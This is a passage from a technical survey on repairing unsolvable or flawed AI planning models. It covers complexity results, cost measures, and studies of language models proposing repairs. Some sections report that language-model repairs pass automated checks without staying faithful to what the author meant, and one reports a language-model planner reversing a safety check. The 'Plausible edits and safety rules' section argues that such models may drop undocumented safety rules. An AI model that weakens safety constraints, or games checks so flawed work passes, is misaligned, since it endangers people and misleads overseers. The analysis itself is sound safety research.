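In the other direction, a program can try each permitted initial state in turn, running a planner on each and reusing the same memory. This may take far longer than a single run but needs hardly any more memory. Göbelbecker and colleagues instead let the program guess the right state and rely on Savitch's theorem, which implies that allowing guesses adds no problems to PSPACE. The result also holds for good and perfect excuses. Because there are only finitely many initial states to choose from, a perfect excuse exists whenever any excuse does.

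The same loop works for edits to the actions, so deciding whether at most *k* atomic repairs make a task solvable is also in PSPACE. For *k* = 0, the question is whether the task already has a plan.

### Why a known plan makes repair easier

If the plan is already known, checking a repair doesn't require a planner. *Change the World* (Lin and Bercher, 2021) studied repair from a single positive plan, meaning one that must work in the repaired model. A program can guess the edits and then simulate the plan in polynomial time. The list of edits is short because only a limited number of facts can be added to or removed from the plan's actions. The problem is therefore in NP.

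When the plan is given, the difficulty of finding a repair depends on which edits are allowed. If the program may only drop preconditions, it has no choices to make and drops each one that is not met as it goes through the plan. If it may only remove delete effects, it must remove every one that would leave a fact false when a later step needs it.

If a repair can remove both deletions and preconditions, it must remove one or the other whenever a step deletes a fact that a later step needs. The smallest repair makes the fewest removals that resolve every such conflict. Finding it is the vertex cover problem on a bipartite graph, with deletions on one side, preconditions on the other, and an edge for each conflict. This problem can be solved in polynomial time.

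Allowing repairs to add effects makes the problem NP-complete, because one added effect can repair many steps at once. Suppose a plan takes the robot into wards A, B, C and D. Each entry needs the robot to be clean and makes it dirty again. The robot passes through an air shower before A, C and D, over a wet mat before A and B, and under a lamp before B and D. The modeller forgot that some of these steps clean the robot. The smallest repair adds the effect *clean* to two actions, for example the air shower and the mat.

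In general this is the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain all elements of a collection. Lin and Bercher turn any instance of it into a repair problem by turning the elements into steps that need and delete one fact, and the sets into harmless actions placed before the steps they cover. The repair problem is still NP-complete when removals are also allowed.

Choosing preconditions to add so that a plan fails is similarly hard. Lin and colleagues prove that repair with only negative plans, which must fail, is NP-complete when all actions are grounded. Their proof uses a single action that must fail in several tasks. In each task, all but a few facts are true at the start, and the action fails only if it requires one of the missing facts. Requiring one of these facts blocks the action in every task where it is missing, so finding the fewest new preconditions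 is the hitting set problem, which their repair program also has to solve in every round.

With action schemas, the problem is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, but it may no longer be in NP because there can be so many ways to attach a predicate to a schema. Each parameter of the predicate can refer to any schema parameter of the right type. If all types match, a predicate with three parameters fits a schema with four in 4³ = 64 ways, and if both have ten parameters, there are ten billion ways. Lin and colleagues show only that the problem is in NEXPTIME, which is like NP except that the proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

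### Recipes that have to produce a given plan

In hierarchical planning, a repair can change the methods, or recipes, instead of the actions. *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?* (Lin and Bercher, 2023) shows that changing the methods so that they can produce every plan in a desired list is NP-complete. This holds even if the only permitted edit is to remove ordering constraints between steps, because even after removing all of them, the program would still have to find out whether the methods can produce the plans.

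The difficulty has been traced to three missing pieces of information: which methods break down which tasks, which step of the plan each resulting action corresponds to, and which method a missing action belongs in. If a modeller supplies the first two, removing actions and ordering constraints takes polynomial time, but adding actions remains NP-complete.

If the modeller also lists plans that the methods must not produce, the problem is NP-hard and belongs to Σ₂ᵖ. A program can confirm that the methods produce a desired plan by checking one way of producing it, but it must rule out every possible way of producing an undesired plan to confirm that the methods cannot produce it.

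### Explaining a plan by correcting somebody's model

Σ₂ᵖ also appears in model reconciliation, which corrects a person's model of a robot. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, but looks needlessly long or even impossible in the person's model. An explanation consists of enough of the differences between the two models to make the plan optimal in the person's model too, once the person has corrected them.

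An explanation always exists, because the robot can list every difference between the two models. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) therefore consider whether there is an explanation of a given size, which is the decision version of finding the shortest one, and prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Its two layers are choosing a set of corrections and checking that every action sequence shorter than the robot's plan fails in the corrected model. The plan's length limits the sequences that matter, which keeps the problem below PSPACE as far as anyone knows.

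A visitor may wonder why the hospital robot calls a nurse before disinfecting itself. It is enough to explain that the dispenser is empty and the nurse brings gel. The visitor does not need to hear about differences that do not affect this plan.

Sreedharan and Bercher write in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most existing programs for this task use blind breadth-first search. One of their alternatives treats the problem as a contest between a leader, who chooses the explanation, and a follower.

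### Four kinds of constraint on the repaired model

*Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) replaces lists of plans with patterns that can express rules such as "never enter before disinfecting", and works out how much harder this makes repair.

They write the patterns in a linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. Its formulas describe non-empty action sequences in which exactly one action happens at each moment. The name of an action is true if that action happens now. Besides "and", "or" and "not" (¬), the logic has these operators:

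- X *p*: there is a next step, and *p* is true from there.
- *p* U *q*: *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* is true until then.
- F *p*: *p* is true now or later.
- G *p*: *p* is true now and at every later step.
- L: this is the last step.

For example, ¬enter U disinfect describes all sequences in which the robot disinfects itself at some point and does not enter the ward before then.

A constraint consists of an initial state, a goal, a pattern and one of four types. The table uses the hospital's usual initial state and goal.

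| Type | Requirement on the repaired model | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Every sequence that fits the pattern is a plan | *Call, disinfect, enter* works |
| Negative | No sequence that fits the pattern is a plan | No sequence that starts with *enter* works |
| Existential | At least one plan fits the pattern | Some plan includes a call |
| Universal | Every plan fits the pattern | Every plan disinfects the robot before it enters |

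A repair is a set of atomic repairs that together satisfy all the constraints. Each constraint has its own initial state and goal, so one repair can cover several tasks. Atomic repairs change only the actions, so the number of useful edits is at most three times the number of actions times the number of facts. For the hospital, this limit is 45, which excludes the ten edits to the initial state and the goal.

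An unsolvable task satisfies every universal constraint, because it has no plan that could violate one. The unrepaired hospital model therefore already satisfies the universal constraint in the table. Getting a working robot also takes an existential constraint, which requires at least one plan to exist.

The constraints also need careful wording. In Sheng and Bercher's Blocksworld example, a robot hand must not pick up a second block before it drops the first. They write this as a universal constraint with an empty goal and the pattern G(pick → X(¬pick U drop)), where the arrow means "if … then". Because the goal is empty, every executable sequence counts as a plan, including one that stops right after a pick. No drop follows that last pick, so the constraint, taken literally, forbids the hand from picking up anything. The pattern G(pick → ¬X(¬drop U pick)) would forbid only a second pick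 without a drop in between.

### How the patterns affect the difficulty

Sheng and Bercher compare three levels of expressiveness. At the lowest, a pattern is a finite list of plans. At the middle level, it may be any formula combined with a limit on the length of the sequences. At the highest, the sequences may be of any length.

At the middle level, a short pattern can describe a huge number of sequences. The pattern call ∧ X¬F call ∧ XX L, where ∧ means "and", covers all three-step sequences that start with a call and contain no other call. There are four such sequences in the hospital. The corresponding pattern for 30 steps has a few dozen symbols and covers more than 500 million sequences.

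The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether a repair with at most *k* edits exists. Each problem is complete for the class shown.

| Constraints | List of plans | Pattern with a length limit | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Negative only | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Existential only | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| Universal only | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any mixture | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

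A program can simulate every plan on a list, but if the constraint gives a length limit instead, there may be too many sequences to simulate. This does not matter for an existential constraint, because one suitable plan is enough and the program can guess it along with the edits. For a positive or negative constraint, a single exception would make the repair wrong. The problem is then to decide whether there is a repair such that every sequence behaves as required, which has the two layers of Σ₂ᵖ.

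To prove that positive constraints really are this hard, Sheng and Bercher start from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Given a logical formula with two groups of variables, *X* and *Y*, can we choose values for *X* that make the formula true whatever the values of *Y*? They encode the choice of *X* in the edits and let the pattern run through the values of *Y*:

1. Each variable gets two actions, one for "true" and one for "false". At first these actions have no preconditions or effects. A further action, *check*, needs a fact *f* that nothing supplies.
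2. For each variable in *X*, a constraint forces the repair to add *f* to the effects of at least one of its two actions. The budget allows exactly one edit per variable. The action left without *f* represents the chosen value.
3. The main constraint covers sequences that set every variable and end with *check*, but only those whose values make the formula false. All of these sequences must be plans.
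4. A sequence that departs from the chosen values of *X* makes *f* true at some point, so *check* works. A sequence that follows them exactly never gets *f*, so *check* fails.

The repair therefore succeeds only if no sequence of the second kind fits the pattern, which means that no values of *Y* make the formula false once the values of *X* are chosen.

### A rule for every plan

Universal constraints are PSPACE-complete even when the pattern is a finite list. Requiring every plan to be on the list excludes infinitely many other sequences, of any length, and a program that checks the constraint has to make sure that none of them is a plan.

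The hardness proof reduces deciding whether a planning task is unsolvable to finding a repair with *k* = 0, where no edits to the model are allowed. It adds one universal constraint to the task, which requires every plan to fit the pattern ⊥, the formula that is always false. No sequence fits this pattern, so the constraint is satisfied only if there are no plans. A repair with zero edits therefore exists exactly if the task is unsolvable.

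Deciding that a task is unsolvable is as hard as deciding that it is solvable, because a program that decides one using polynomial memory can decide the other by reversing its answer. Hence the repair problem is PSPACE-hard. The framework ignores the empty plan, but this does not affect the difficulty, because one can add a final action that requires the old goal and achieves a new one, so that every plan has at least one step. An empty list of plans means the same as ⊥, so the proof covers all three levels of expressiveness.

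The problem is also no harder than PSPACE. After guessing the edits, the program searches for a plan that breaks the rule. It guesses this plan one action at a time and stores only the current state and the parts of the formula that are still unmet. For the hospital rule, it stores whether the robot has disinfected itself and whether the robot has broken the rule, but not the actions taken so far. If it finds no sequence that both reaches the goal and breaks the rule, the constraint holds.

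In the full logic, universal and negative constraints are interchangeable, because "every plan fits the pattern" means the same as "no plan fits its negation", and any pattern can be negated. They differ in the table because the negation of a finite list is not a finite list.

### Changing the scenario instead of the effects

Gigante and colleagues also distinguish between requiring at least one suitable plan and requiring every plan to be suitable, but they allow different changes, namely to the task's initial state, goal or preconditions. They exclude changes to effects because many would be unrealistic, such as making a machine stop consuming resources, and because of the free-editing trick.

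Gigante and colleagues define an existential scenario as a task, reached by as few changes as possible, with at least one plan that satisfies a given formula. In a universal scenario, there must be at least one plan, and every plan must satisfy the formula. Requiring a plan excludes unsolvable tasks, which would otherwise satisfy any formula because they have no plans to violate it. In one of their examples, a delivery truck must always return to the depot after its last delivery. Adding "the truck is at the depot" to the goal achieves this.

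Their formulas describe states, whereas those of Sheng and Bercher describe actions. If a nurse answers a call and wipes the robot down (change 7), *call, enter* is a plan in which the robot is clean but never performs the disinfect action. A rule requiring that action would rule out this plan, but a rule that the robot must be clean in the ward would allow it. Sheng and Bercher chose actions because a log of executed actions is often more reliable than information about the states between them, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

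| | Initial state | Goal | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Universal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | In NEXP^NP; exact class unknown |

All six problems are at least as hard as planning, because if the formula is always true and the budget is zero, a scenario exists if and only if the task has a plan. For changes to the initial state, the program can again try one state at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

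The results for goals and preconditions depend on an unusual way of counting edits. Goals and preconditions may be any logical formula, and one edit adds or removes a single state in which the formula is true. An existential scenario then needs at most one change to the goal, because the program can find any action sequence that satisfies the rule and add its last state to the states that satisfy the goal. In the hospital example, the added state could be one in which the robot is in the hall and has called a nurse.

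For a universal scenario, the program counts the goal states that some rule-breaking plan can reach, since all of these must be removed from the goal. If there are more of them than the number of edits allowed, no scenario exists. Otherwise, the program makes sure that at least one rule-following plan remains, if necessary by using a leftover edit to add a new goal state. It stores only the count, so polynomial memory is enough.

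A narrow exception to a precondition can count as fewer edits than removing the precondition. Dropping *gel* from the preconditions of disinfect makes the action applicable in eight more states, so it counts as eight edits. Allowing disinfect without gel only in the robot's starting state counts as one edit and also makes the task solvable. Allowing the unwashed robot to enter the ward from that state also counts as one edit.

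This is also why universal scenarios may be harder when preconditions change. With 30 facts, there are about a billion states in which a repair could change whether an action is applicable, and the repair may have to list many of them. Gigante and colleagues' algorithm guesses this list, which can take exponential time, and uses a hypothetical subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. That places the problem in NEXP^NP, but they have not proved that it is that hard. Sheng and Bercher's result does not settle the question, because atomic repairs add or remove whole facts and a list of them is always short.

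### What the classes mean for running time

A complexity class describes how hard the worst inputs become as they grow, so it does not predict how long a particular repair will take. Repair from a known plan is NP-complete even without schemas, yet Lin and colleagues found optimal repairs within a second for all but one of their flawed domains. Two problems in the same class can also differ greatly in how long they take to solve in practice. Finding an excuse is in the same class as planning, but Göbelbecker and colleagues' optimal search did not find one within half an hour for a ring of 16 rooms.

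The complexity classes are more useful for choosing tools. When the problem is in NP, Lin and Bercher recommend solvers for logical formulas or integer programs. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot's constraint solver is one such tool. Such a solver can return the edits together with a plan, and anyone can check both quickly. Unless NP equals PSPACE, there is in general no similarly short proof that no plan breaks a rule.

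Checking a universal rule, one that every plan must satisfy, changes the worst-case complexity from NP to PSPACE for methods that start from known plans. For methods that start from an unsolvable task alone, deciding whether a small enough repair exists is already PSPACE-complete, and it remains so with the rule. The check may still add a lot of time, because a planner can stop at the first plan it finds, while a program confirming the rule has to rule out every plan that would break it.

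## Choosing among repairs that all work

Any one of nine edits makes the hospital robot's task solvable, so counting edits doesn't help to choose between them. For example, change 1 delivers gel, change 5 lets the robot go among patients unwashed, and change 8 uses a phone call to put the robot in the ward.

Counting edits can also mislead when repairs differ in size. If a nurse answers the robot's call with an ultraviolet lamp, the correct repair takes two edits, so it ranks below the teleporting phone call. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher note the same problem in benchmark tests, where a method that looks for the fewest edits can miss the correct repair because a smaller one also works.

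Bercher and colleagues consider the choice among working repairs a research question in its own right, and one that researchers have neglected.

### Weights and distances

A modeller can give each edit a weight and look for the repair with the lowest total, as Göbelbecker and colleagues do for excuses and Gragera and colleagues do for missing effects. If the aim is to correct mistakes in the model, edits that correct less probable mistakes can get higher weights. Suppose one repair corrects two mistakes that each have a probability of 10 percent, another corrects a third mistake that has a probability of 1 percent, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of the first two without the third is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.99 percent. The chance of the third alone is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 percent. So the repair with two edits is more likely to be right.

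If each edit has weight log((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the mistake it corrects, the repair with the lowest total weight is the most probable one. When all mistakes are equally probable and *p* is below 1/2, this is the repair with the fewest edits.

Few modellers know these probabilities, and sometimes the cost should measure effort instead. If the model is accurate and the dispenser is empty, the cost of adding gel should be the effort of filling the dispenser. Neither kind of cost includes harm. Change 5 takes no effort, and superfluous preconditions are a common mistake, so its cost is low either way. A modeller could add a penalty for the risk to patients, but any finite penalty can turn out to be too low. If change 5 costs 100 even with the penalty and every other working repair costs at least 101, the method will remove the hygiene rule.

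Another option is to measure the distance between the old and the new model. Bercher and colleagues describe a proposal to use graph edit distance, which represents each model as a network and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. This favours repairs that keep most of what the modeller wrote. But the distance only reflects how the models are written. Splitting enter into two actions, one for opening the door and one for rolling through it, would change the network a lot but barely affect the robot's behaviour. Change 5 lets unwashed robots into the ward even though it removes only a single link.

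### Comparing the plans before and after

A more direct test is to compare the plans that the two models allow. The original hospital task has no plans, so every repair adds some. A task that was already solvable, such as the same errand on a day when there is gel in the hall, makes a more useful comparison. The table counts all plans of up to three steps for that errand.

| Model | Plans | New plans |
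|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 4 | |
| Change 4: disinfect no longer needs gel | 4 | 0 |
| Change 5: enter no longer needs clean | 7 | 3 |
| Change 6: call adds gel | 4 | 0 |
| Change 7: call adds clean | 6 | 2 |
| Change 8: call adds at-ward | 15 | 11 |

The comparison identifies the three changes that let the robot enter the ward without a disinfect step. However, it flags change 7 even if a nurse wipes the robot down, in which case the new plans are fine. It also does not detect the error in change 4, because that error only matters when the gel has run out.

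A single edit to a precondition can admit a huge number of plans, because the precondition restricts every plan that uses the action. Suppose the robot can do ten different things in the hall that don't affect its cleanliness, such as calling a nurse or charging its battery. On a day with gel, the unrepaired model then has 66,045 plans of up to six steps. Change 5 adds another 111,111, one for each sequence of up to five of these actions followed by entering unwashed. If enter is a schema that covers 20 wards, the same edit lets the robot enter any of them unwashed.

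A planner is also likely to return one of the unwanted plans. Following a rule usually takes extra steps, so dropping the rule allows shorter plans. After change 5, the shortest plan is to enter at once, and an optimal planner will return it even when the dispenser is full.

Bercher and colleagues suggest requiring that a repair add plans without removing any, since making one plan work can stop others from working. Checking this can be very hard. The plans of a classical task form a regular language, and deciding whether one regular language contains another is PSPACE-complete in general. For hierarchical tasks, some comparisons are undecidable. Changes 4 to 8 all keep every old plan, so the requirement wouldn't protect the hygiene rule.

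A cheaper way is to compare samples of plans. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, do this to grade models that a language model has written from a description in English. They take a set of plans *P* from a correct reference model and a set *P′* from the new model, and test each set in the other model:

score = ½ (share of *P* that works in the new model + share of *P′* that works in the reference model)

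If the first share is high and the second is low, the new model probably allows too much. The reverse suggests it is too strict. Someone repairing a model has no correct model to compare it with, but could use the old model as the reference on tasks it already solves.

The score depends heavily on which plans we sample. For change 5 on a day with gel, all the old plans still work, so the first share is always 1. If we compare only the shortest plan from each model, the second share is 0 and the score is 0.5. With all plans of up to three steps, the second share is 4/7 and the score is 0.79. With all plans of up to ten steps, the second share is 1,013/1,023 and the score is 0.995. The score is almost perfect because most long plans happen to include a disinfect step, even though the model no longer contains the hygiene rule.

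### Asking which repair is likely

None of these measures takes into account what the words in the model mean. Caglar and colleagues proposed using language models for this, since they have absorbed a great deal of text about everyday life. They define the likelihood of a repair as

P(*M*₂ | *M*₁, *U*)

where *M*₁ is the current model, *M*₂ is the repaired model and *U* is the purpose of the repair. The purpose matters because a likely correction to a faulty record may be an unlikely change to the world. For their experiments they chose the second purpose, so a good repair was one that somebody could realistically carry out.

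They took solvable tasks from five domains and deleted between one and four facts from each initial state. They also decided in advance which edits would be reasonable. In a travel domain, for instance, a repair could start a bus or taxi service between neighbouring cities but not distant ones. In a cleaning domain, a repair could clear chairs and tables from the robot's path, but not walls. In a bartending domain, it could mark a glass as clean but not add a finished drink. As with excuses, the edits changed only the initial state.

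Caglar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since overtaken, in three set-ups:

- The language model proposed a repair by itself.
- A search procedure collected repairs that worked, and the language model chose the most reasonable.
- The language model ranked up to 20 edits, and a search procedure looked for a working repair that used the highest-ranked edits possible. Each edit cost more than all the edits ranked above it put together.

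The table gives the results for GPT-4. In the second half of the experiment, the repair also had to make a given plan work.

| Set-up | No plan given: working repairs, of 564 | Of these, reasonable | Plan given: working repairs, of 563 | Of these, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 399 | 136 | 493 | 264 |
| Search, then GPT-4 chooses | 464 | 81 | 258 | 164 |
| GPT-4 ranks, then search | 270 | 56 | 375 | 278 |

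The middle row contains sums of the published results for the five domains, because the printed totals are much lower (198 instead of 464, and 170 instead of 258). Caglar and colleagues conclude that the language model alone did better than either combination with search, but the results for the separate domains seem more mixed. Search followed by a choice found the most working repairs when no plan was given, and ranking followed by search found slightly more repairs that were reasonable when there was a plan.

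GPT-4 was better at finding repairs that work than at finding reasonable ones, which is surprising if its strength is everyday knowledge. When it was used alone and given no plan, only about a third of its working repairs were reasonable. In the Logistics domain it repaired 65 of 69 tasks, but only one of those repairs was reasonable. GPT-3.5-turbo did far worse, with nine reasonable repairs in 484 tasks.

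### Language models since then

In *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to add preconditions that a modeller had forgotten. In their main example, a simulated robot has to heat milk. The pouring action doesn't require a container, so the robot pours the milk over a sandwich. GPT-4 receives a description of the result, lists possible causes and proposes a precondition, which it then translates into the planning language. The planner tries again with the stricter action.

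If the new precondition leaves the task without a plan, GPT-4 looks for another object in the surroundings, such as a cup. The system responds to an unsolvable task by supplying what is missing, and has no step that removes a precondition.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on nine kitchen tasks, each lacking one or two preconditions, with five runs per task. It succeeded in every run on seven tasks, and in 80 and 60 percent of runs on the other two. In the failed runs, GPT-4 correctly identified in words that the milk must go into a container, but wrongly classified the existing predicates as enough to express this. Three systems in which a language model planned the robot's actions directly succeeded in at most 20 percent of runs on the two longer types of task. One of them reversed a safety check, so the robot could pick up a sandwich only if it was too hot for the robot to tolerate.

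Like the method that tests plans in a simulator, this one learns only from observed failures. Spilled milk is easy to describe, but an infection may go unnoticed for days, and nothing connects it to the `enter` action.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested 14 open-weight models and OpenAI's older GPT-4o on 12 of the domains that Lin and colleagues had damaged for their work on negative plans. One prompt contained only the damaged domain and asked for plausible corrections. The other also included the plans that had to work and those that had to fail. The table gives each repair's F₁ score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of these test plans that behaved as required.

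| Method | Plans in the prompt | F₁ | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic method of Lin and colleagues | (uses the plans directly) | 0.49 | 100% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | no | 0.38 | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | no | 0.53 | 50% |
| GLM 5.2 (June 2026), high reasoning effort | no | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, high reasoning effort | yes | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), high reasoning effort | yes | 0.82 | 92% |

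The best language models now identify planted errors much more accurately than the symbolic method, which ignores names. But their repairs are less reliable, because they often fail some of the tests and a repair has to pass them all. In Thoughtful, a domain based on a card game, GLM 5.2 without the plans and DeepSeek V4 Pro with them each passed only 6 percent of the tests.

Adding the plans to the prompt didn't improve the best F₁ score. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suspect long plans take up too much of a model's context window. With the plans included, some models exceeded the window or gave answers the program could not read. If repeated attempts also failed, the result counted as an empty repair.

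The scores may also be too high, because the domains and their corrections are public and the models may have memorized some answers during training. The researchers ran each model only once per domain and setting. They also left out a domain with deliberately misleading names, because they wanted to test how well the models use names.

Lutalo and Bercher (2026), in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, asked a language model to add missing steps to hierarchical recipes so that the recipes could produce a given plan. They removed all names, replaced the actions with numbers, and left the actions' preconditions and effects out of the prompt. One program first removed the recipes that could not contribute to the plan, and another checked the model's answer.

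Of 156 damaged tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini repaired 145 and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b repaired 140. An optimal symbolic method repaired 57 within 20 minutes per task, and a faster version that doesn't guarantee the smallest repair repaired 76. In nine of its 11 failures, o4-mini proposed repairs that still could not produce the plan, and in the other two it used forbidden edits. Failures were more common for plans longer than about 40 steps. The smallest repair was known for 57 tasks, and o4-mini found one of that size for 42 of them.

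Language models can now solve many repair problems even when nothing in the problem indicates what the actions mean. These results don't show whether the repairs were sensible, because an answer counted as correct if the recipes could produce the plan, even if it put a missing step in the wrong recipe.

### Repairs that change what the author meant

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Rosa, Santos and colleagues, examines whether a repaired task still matches its author's description. A language model (gpt-4.1-mini) reads an English description and writes the objects, initial state and goal for an existing domain model. A planner must then find a valid plan, and a second call to the language model, acting as a critic, must judge the task faithful to the description. If the task fails a check, the language model gets a report of the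 problems and up to two chances to fix them. Rosa and colleagues then compared the final version with a reference that was written in advance and not used during repair.

In one set of 60 tasks, 58 percent passed all the checks but only 42 percent matched the reference. In another set, repair raised the share of accepted tasks from 40 to 42 percent, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67 to 57 percent. The gap between passing and matching was widest for tasks with time or numbers, where 73 percent passed and 7 percent matched when the prompt included an example. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern for the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

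A mismatch doesn't prove that a task is wrong, because there may be several good ways to write it. Rosa and colleagues therefore read 24 of the results themselves and judged whether each was faithful to the description.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic's verdict matched theirs in 13 of 24 cases. Of the tasks it accepted, 75 percent were faithful, compared with 71 percent of the whole sample, so its approval was almost no evidence that a task was faithful. The sample is small, and a stronger critic might do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on a language model to judge whether a repair has preserved the meaning.

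### Plausible edits and safety rules

A language model might well keep the hospital's hygiene rule. The words robot, ward and clean suggest infection control, so dropping clean from the preconditions of enter looks suspicious. The study of open-weight models offers some indirect support. About half of the planted errors made the domains too permissive, and GLM 5.2 could hardly have found 83 percent of all errors without correcting many of these. But the missing conditions came from well-known domains, and the reasons for them were often obvious. For example, a robot hand can't pick up a block that has another block on top of it.

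Many safety rules have reasons that the model does not contain. Suppose the ward treats infectious patients and keeps its air pressure below that of the corridor, so that germs stay inside. The containment fails if the ward door and the corridor door are open at the same time. The modeller therefore makes corridor-door-closed a precondition of enter, without recording why. If the corridor door then jams open, the robot has no plan. Dropping the precondition looks like a natural correction, since the robot can physically enter the ward while the corridor door is open.

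Choosing repairs by likelihood may even favor removing such rules. Most descriptions of robots and doors contain no condition like this one, so a language model that has learned what is typical could classify it as an error, especially if the description doesn't give the reason for it.

The benchmark of Caglar and colleagues contains a similar ambiguity. In one domain, only trucks marked as ready may carry packages, and marking a truck as ready counts as a reasonable repair. That repair is fine if somebody then gets the truck ready, but if "ready" means the truck has passed a brake inspection, it could falsify a safety record.

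This is only an argument, since none of these studies tests whether a language model keeps a rule when the planning model omits the reason for it. A direct test would take planning models with documented safety rules, remove the documentation, create tasks that are unsolvable only because of those rules, and count how often the language model's proposed repair drops a rule.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend combining the two approaches, with a language model ranking the candidates and a symbolic method guaranteeing that the result passes every test. The guarantee would protect the hygiene rule only if the tests covered it. Otherwise, the rule would be kept only if the language model ranked another working repair above change 5.

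## How a repair can remove a safety rule, and how to detect it

In the hospital model, the ward's hygiene rule is a single precondition, clean, in the action enter. Designers can also write such a rule elsewhere, and its location determines which repairs can remove it.

### Four places for a safety rule

| Where the rule is | Hospital example | An edit that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | enter needs clean | Drop clean from enter |
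| Goal | The goal is at-ward and clean | Drop clean from the goal |
| Condition on the whole run | A robot in the ward is clean at every moment | Delete or relax the condition |
| Missing action | No action unlocks the isolation room | Add an action that does |

Existing repair methods protect a rule best when it is in the goal. Suppose the goal is at-ward and clean, instead of at-ward alone. Then only changes 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 still make the task solvable. After change 5, for example, the robot can enter unwashed, but it isn't clean at the end. Excuses may not change goal facts, which also rules out change 2 as an excuse. Welt and colleagues never remove a variable that appears in the goal. But a goal applies only to the last state. If the robot had to fetch something from the ward and come back, it could go in dirty and disinfect itself afterwards.

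PDDL3, a 2006 extension of the standard planning language, has a notation for conditions on the whole run. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) lets modellers put these conditions in the domain file, partly to express safety conditions and legal requirements that "are not physical limitations". This separates policy from physics, which a list of preconditions does not do. The condition `always p` requires *p* in every state, `sometime p` requires it in at least one, and `sometime-before p q` requires *q* to be true in some state before any state where *p* is true. The hygiene rule becomes "always: if at-ward, then clean".

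PDDL3 conditions describe states, so they cannot directly express "never enter before disinfecting". *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* proposes conditions on actions instead, such as requiring a truck to refuel before it drives.

PDDL3 also lets a modeller mark a condition as a preference, which a plan can violate with a penalty. If clean were only a preferred precondition of enter, the hospital task would be solvable without any repair. The plan would be to enter unwashed and incur the penalty.

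A safety rule is hardest to recognise when the designer enforces it by leaving out an action, because nothing in the model records the rule. Göbelbecker and colleagues mention a forgotten action for unlocking a door as a good reason to edit the actions. But the designer may have left that action out on purpose, because the robot must not unlock the door, and the model would be identical in both cases.

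### Compiling a rule into the actions

Many planners cannot handle conditions on the whole run, so a compiler first translates them into ordinary facts and actions. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents one such compiler, TCORE. With it, an ordinary planner solved 311 of 416 test tasks, while the best of five other approaches solved 235.

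TCORE uses regression to work out what must be true before an action for a formula to be true after it. For a formula φ and an action *a*, it replaces every fact *f* in φ with "*a* makes *f* true, or *f* is already true and *a* does not make it false". If φ holds after *a* only when some condition holds before it, that condition becomes a precondition of *a*.

Suppose the hospital's designer gives enter only its physical precondition, at-hall, and states the hygiene rule separately as "not at-ward, or clean". Enter always makes at-ward true and never affects clean, so regression turns the rule into "not true, or clean", which reduces to "clean". TCORE adds clean to the preconditions of enter and leaves the other two actions unchanged. The resulting enter action is identical to the one in the original hospital model, which lists at-hall and clean together without marking which one is the hygiene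 rule.

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, compile conditions into action schemas without creating a separate action for every combination of objects. One of their examples is the rule that block b₁ must never be on the table. Regression gives the action for putting blocks down an extra precondition, part of which is that the block is not b₁. To someone who doesn't know the rule, the exception for b₁ looks like a mistake.

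Rules about order need a record of what has happened. For "the robot must have been clean before it is in the ward", TCORE adds a monitoring fact, say `seen-clean`. The action `disinfect` makes it true, and `enter` requires it. A repair program can edit this fact like any other, for example by making it true at the start or adding it to the effects of `call`. After either edit, `seen-clean` could be true even if the robot had never been clean.

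For a `sometime` condition, such as a requirement that the robot call a nurse at some point, TCORE adds a fact to the goal that becomes true only when the robot has called one. The protections for goal facts therefore apply to this requirement, but not to prohibitions such as the hygiene rule, which TCORE turns into preconditions.

Bonassi and colleagues prove that the compiled task has a plan if and only if the original task has one that obeys the conditions. This guarantee no longer holds once somebody edits the compiled actions. Repairing the uncompiled model and recompiling every candidate is safer. Change 5 is then impossible, because the uncompiled action enter has no precondition clean to remove. After change 8, the compiler would add clean to the preconditions of call, so a phone call could no longer put an unwashed robot in the ward. After change 3, the compiler would report that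 the initial state already breaks the rule.

### Shielding: making a forbidden state unreachable

In planning task shielding, the goal describes a forbidden condition, and Pozanco and colleagues edit the actions until no plan reaches it. They use three kinds of edit:

- adding a precondition to an action
- removing a fact from those an action makes true
- adding a fact to those an action makes false

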